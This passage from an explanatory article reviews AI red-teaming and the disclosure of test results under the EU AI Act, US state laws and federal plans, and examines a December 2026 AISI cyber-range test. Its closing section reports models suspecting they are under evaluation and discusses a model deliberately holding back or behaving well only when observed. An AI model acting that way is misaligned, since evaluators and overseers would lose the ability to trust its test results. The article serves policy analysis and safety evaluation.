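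Security teams would also have to change. Programmers can often fix a software bug with a small code change, but many weaknesses in AI have no known fix. Researchers have spent over a decade on adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a model, with little progress. Sinha and colleagues compare them to Spectre, a class of flaws in computer processors that engineers can't fully patch. The industry has responded to Spectre by blocking specific attacks where possible, making others harder and adding further layers of defence. In a red-team report, "mitigated" may therefore mean only that an attack has become harder.

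The paper discusses the opposing view that AI differs in kind from other software and that testers should concentrate on its particular problems. Some people who hold this view want separate disclosure centres and bug bounties for AI. Others fear that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness lies in the model or in the code around it.

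This reply is good for harms that involve an attacker, but much weaker for harms that don't, such as a chatbot misinforming an ordinary user or damaging their mental health. Imitating an adversary is a poor way to discover how a chatbot affects people who mean no harm. The authors do include these harms among the risks they consider, and they recommend consulting psychologists and sociologists about them.

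The authors also do not test their proposal by comparing merged teams with separate ones. They rely largely on the precedent of cyber red-teaming, which adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices. That makes it plausible that security teams can learn to test AI, although those earlier technologies did not converse with users as AI systems can.

The proposal also narrows the meaning of "red-teaming". In 2024 the authors were open to a "big-tent" meaning, but by 2025 they called emulating adversaries its defining feature. The narrower meaning makes it easier to judge whether a test succeeded, because the team either achieves the attacker's goal or doesn't. It would also exclude much of what companies and governments had been calling red-teaming, including some DEF CON challenges.

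## Testing and disclosure rules in the EU and the United States, 2024 to 2026

The European Union wrote adversarial testing into law with its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, before President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110. Several US states have since passed laws that mostly concern what companies must publish about safety. Feffer and his co-authors discussed the US order but not the Act, and the state laws came after their paper. Their four minimum reporting items are still useful for assessing these laws because they are short and don't depend on any one legal system.

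### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. These are, roughly, risks that come with the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

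The order's interim clause covered only tests that a company happened to run, whereas Article 55 requires the company to test. But the Act doesn't define adversarial testing, and Article 55 sets no minimum for the testers' time, skill or access. Under Recital 114, an explanatory passage in the Act, companies should evaluate a model particularly before it first goes on the market. The recital allows "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so companies don't have to use an external red team.

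Annex XI of the Act requires providers to document their evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe their measures for adversarial testing, such as red-teaming, and adaptations, such as fine-tuning. These requirements cover three of the four reporting items fairly well but omit the resources used for testing.

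The bigger gap is that providers must give this documentation to regulators on request, but not to the public. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists a public summary of a model's training content among the duties, but no public summary of its testing. Outsiders may therefore learn more about a model's training data than about its testing.

The Code of Practice of July 2025 fills in some of the detail and is meant to help providers show that they comply with the Act. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that the code is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and, with some exceptions, to use independent external evaluators. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic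 and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but it is still bound by Article 55 and can show compliance in another way.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027, under special rules noted in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission gained the power to fine providers a year after the duties began, in August 2026, with a maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A 2026 regulation also revised the timetable for several duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which are a separate category. The Commission has therefore had only four months in which it could punish a company for weak adversarial testing, and a company could still dispute what counts as weak.

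### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework but does not prescribe any red-team test. With each new frontier model, developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's law leaves companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, while government bodies check their claims. The paper says the state still needs to strengthen those checks by building up the organisations that can evaluate models. Until it does, the state will rely on trusting companies' claims more than on verifying them.

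New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar, except that Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits. According to MeriTalk SLG, the Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law sets the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in revenue.

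StateScoop describes the Illinois requirement as outside evaluation of a company's safety practices by auditors without financial conflicts of interest. Such an audit may not involve testing, because an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own procedures without trying to make a model fail. Feffer and his co-authors worried that red-teaming could be treated as a stamp of approval, and a clean audit could easily be treated the same way.

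### The Massachusetts proposal

Massachusetts may go further. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224*, an amendment of 23 July 2026, would require large developers to publish a risk report and renew it at least every 180 days. The report would have to set out the company's threat models, main mitigations and remaining risk, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion.

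Outside evaluators would also assess the models themselves at least every 120 days. They would get access to the company's most capable models and unredacted documents, and the company would have to give reasonable answers to their questions. They would state whether they disagreed with the company's claims and publish a version of their findings within 30 days of delivering them. The amendment never uses the word "red-teaming", but its requirements are much closer to what Feffer and his coauthors wanted than a law that requires red-teaming without giving details.

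Under the amendment, evaluators could not depend on the developer financially, though the developer could pay them at market rates if no other funding existed. Payment could not be tied to the results, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract in four months still has a reason to soften criticism of the developer. The amendment partly addresses this by requiring evaluators to declare their funding to the state's attorney general, who would also look into public or pooled funding.

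The amendment is weaker on timing because it ties evaluations to the calendar and to risk reports, not to releases. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Mathrubhumi (2026), and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) for its successor on 17 November, 75 days later. On a 120-day cycle, a company could release a model and replace it between two evaluations. External teams could comment publicly, but a bad evaluation would not block a release.

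The proposal may also fail within weeks. The state Senate passed it on 24 July as part of a borrowing package for economic development (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The House version contains no such provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, 2026). They were still negotiating on 3 December. If they don't agree on a text by the end of the session on 5 January, the bill lapses.

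Anthropic supports the Massachusetts bill, while Google and OpenAI object to it, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Information. In August OpenAI urged the negotiators to copy Illinois instead, and Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026) reports that the company warned of confusion. Companies have a fair complaint about facing different rules in every state, but the states could make their rules match by adopting the stricter version.

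### Federal plans

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system, partly because the Commerce Department had used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what testing it involves or compare that testing with the paper's list.

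Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. According to *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office, the bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus across US states and other countries on implementing and publishing such frameworks. This consensus is more about explaining testing policies than about how to test.

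### The rules against the four reporting items

| Rule | Resources used | Success against preset goals | Mitigations | Other evaluations | Who sees the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not specified | Criteria, metrics and results | Adaptations such as fine-tuning | Evaluation strategies and results | Regulators, on request |
| California, New York and Illinois | Not specified | Company's own risk thresholds; summary of results | General approach, in the safety framework | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The public, with redactions |
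| Massachusetts (pending) | Evaluators' names and methods, but not hours or cost | Remaining risk, without preset test goals | Main mitigations, with an outside assessment | Company's assessments and an outside evaluation | The public, with redactions |

None of these rules covers the first item, although it would be the easiest to supply, because an attacker could learn almost nothing from the number of hours testers spent.

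The US state laws are also narrower than they appear in the table, because they concern catastrophic risks. They would mostly not cover a chatbot that gives users false information, like the ones at DEF CON. The Massachusetts amendment, however, would have the attorney general explore licensing evaluators to check models against standards for less severe harms.

### Standard reports and the case against them

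Researchers have proposed more uniform ways of reporting tests and flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) calls for a standard form for outsiders who find a flaw in an AI system, legal protection for them, and a way to pass their reports to every company affected. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should report about its chemical and biological evaluations. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also been drafting a document on red-teaming, in a series on testing AI.

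Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, are more concerned with what happens before and after the test. They would start red-teaming before a system exists, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue until the system is retired. Organisations would track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it where appropriate and check that the fix had not caused new problems. Without this follow-up, they argue, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise", which is close to Feffer's complaint about security theater.

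Majumdar and colleagues, however, disagree with Feffer's 2025 paper with Sinha and others about what "red-teaming" means. That paper makes imitating an adversary the defining feature of red-teaming, while Majumdar and colleagues think the security industry has wrongly narrowed the term to that. A standard reporting form could avoid the dispute by requiring testers to describe what they did, whatever they call it.

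Publishing a working attack can help criminals, and publishing details of a model's design can help competitors. The Massachusetts amendment has a sensible answer to both problems. A company could redact its public report and stop evaluators from copying or removing documents, but the evaluators would see the full version and state publicly whether the redactions were appropriate. Readers would then rely on the evaluators' judgment of the redactions instead of the company's.

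Cost is a weaker objection for the companies that these state laws target. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, note that manual red-teaming needs skilled people, planning and a lot of time, which makes frequent tests difficult. A small firm might struggle to run such tests every four months, but a developer with revenue above $500 million can afford them.

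The most serious objection is that standards may come too early. A common measure is the attack success rate, the share of hostile prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Srivastava and colleagues warn that this rate can change from one session to the next and that comparing it across different applications can mislead. Even good numbers can be compared badly. ProPakistani based its headline *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) partly on pass rates of 71.4 and 68.6 percent, although the testers placed the gap within the margin of error.

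Tests also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 a model first completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). By December two models had completed a much harder one, so a law that named the April test as its standard would already look outdated. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That seems right for tests and pass marks, but it is a weak argument against requiring every company to state its testers' hours, goals and fixes, which will be worth knowing whichever test is used.

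### A test from December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published its results on the harder network on 1 December. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research, and AISI did not deliberately add any vulnerabilities. Three OpenAI models each started on a machine with network access but no login details. Their goal was to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research division's main administrator account.

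The model was the attacker in this test, so the test measured what a model could do for a criminal, not whether a criminal could get past the model's safeguards. The test fits the broad definition in the 2023 order, and AISI's account is strong on two of the four items.

The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra, which would come to about $2,000 at the median price. But the $168 appears to cover only the use of the model. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its design. That work must have cost far more.

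AISI set a precise goal in advance. GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 runs it completed; an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which suggests that the task was not too easy.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its tests did not measure mitigations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI measured it on its own test, and a determined attacker can try more than once.

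Other documents also contain evaluations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, gives success rates of 63 percent on easy challenges, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones, with no elite challenge solved. The difficulty labels are rough, since the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Together these sources cover all four items reasonably well, but nobody was required to put the information in one place, and readers could confuse the two Astra models.

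AISI's list of test conditions is at least as useful as the price. The network had automated protection but no human defenders. Its software lacked recent security updates, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. On the other hand, AISI thought larger budgets, better tools or a human operator might have improved the models' results. Without these details, a company could learn very little about its own network from "solved in every completed run". The paper's minimum list should explicitly include them, but it doesn't.

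### Two findings from 2024, revisited

Feffer and his co-authors found no exercise that had led a company to withhold a model. That record no longer fully holds. Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to critical industry partners, citing cybersecurity risks, as ProPakistani reported in May 2026. Mathrubhumi reports that OpenAI delayed public access to GPT-6 Astra after the model reached the "Critical" cyber threshold in the company's own safety framework, though this is a thin source for an important claim. The companies limited or delayed these releases rather than cancelling them, and outsiders don't know who recommended what. Both cases still count against the co-authors' suspicion that an internal team would never recommend holding back a product.

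The finding that costs go undisclosed has also weakened, but less. Besides the $168, AISI, a government tester, reported a cost of $1.73 for one challenge that GPT-5.5 solved in under eleven minutes. Both figures cover machine time, which is easy to meter, but not the wages of the people who designed the tests. The new laws don't require developers to disclose such costs.

Models also often show signs of suspecting a test, a newer problem that better reporting can't remove. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than before. AISI reported in December that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. A developer could fill in all four reporting items honestly and still describe only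 how its model behaves when it suspects a test.

The damage depends on what the test is for. A model can't fake an administrator's password hash, so the successes on Zero Energy are solid evidence of ability, whatever the model suspected. A failure is less informative because the model might have held back. Reassuring results, such as a model refusing a criminal's request or leaving a forbidden file alone, are the most worrying, because a model that behaves well only under observation would produce the same results.
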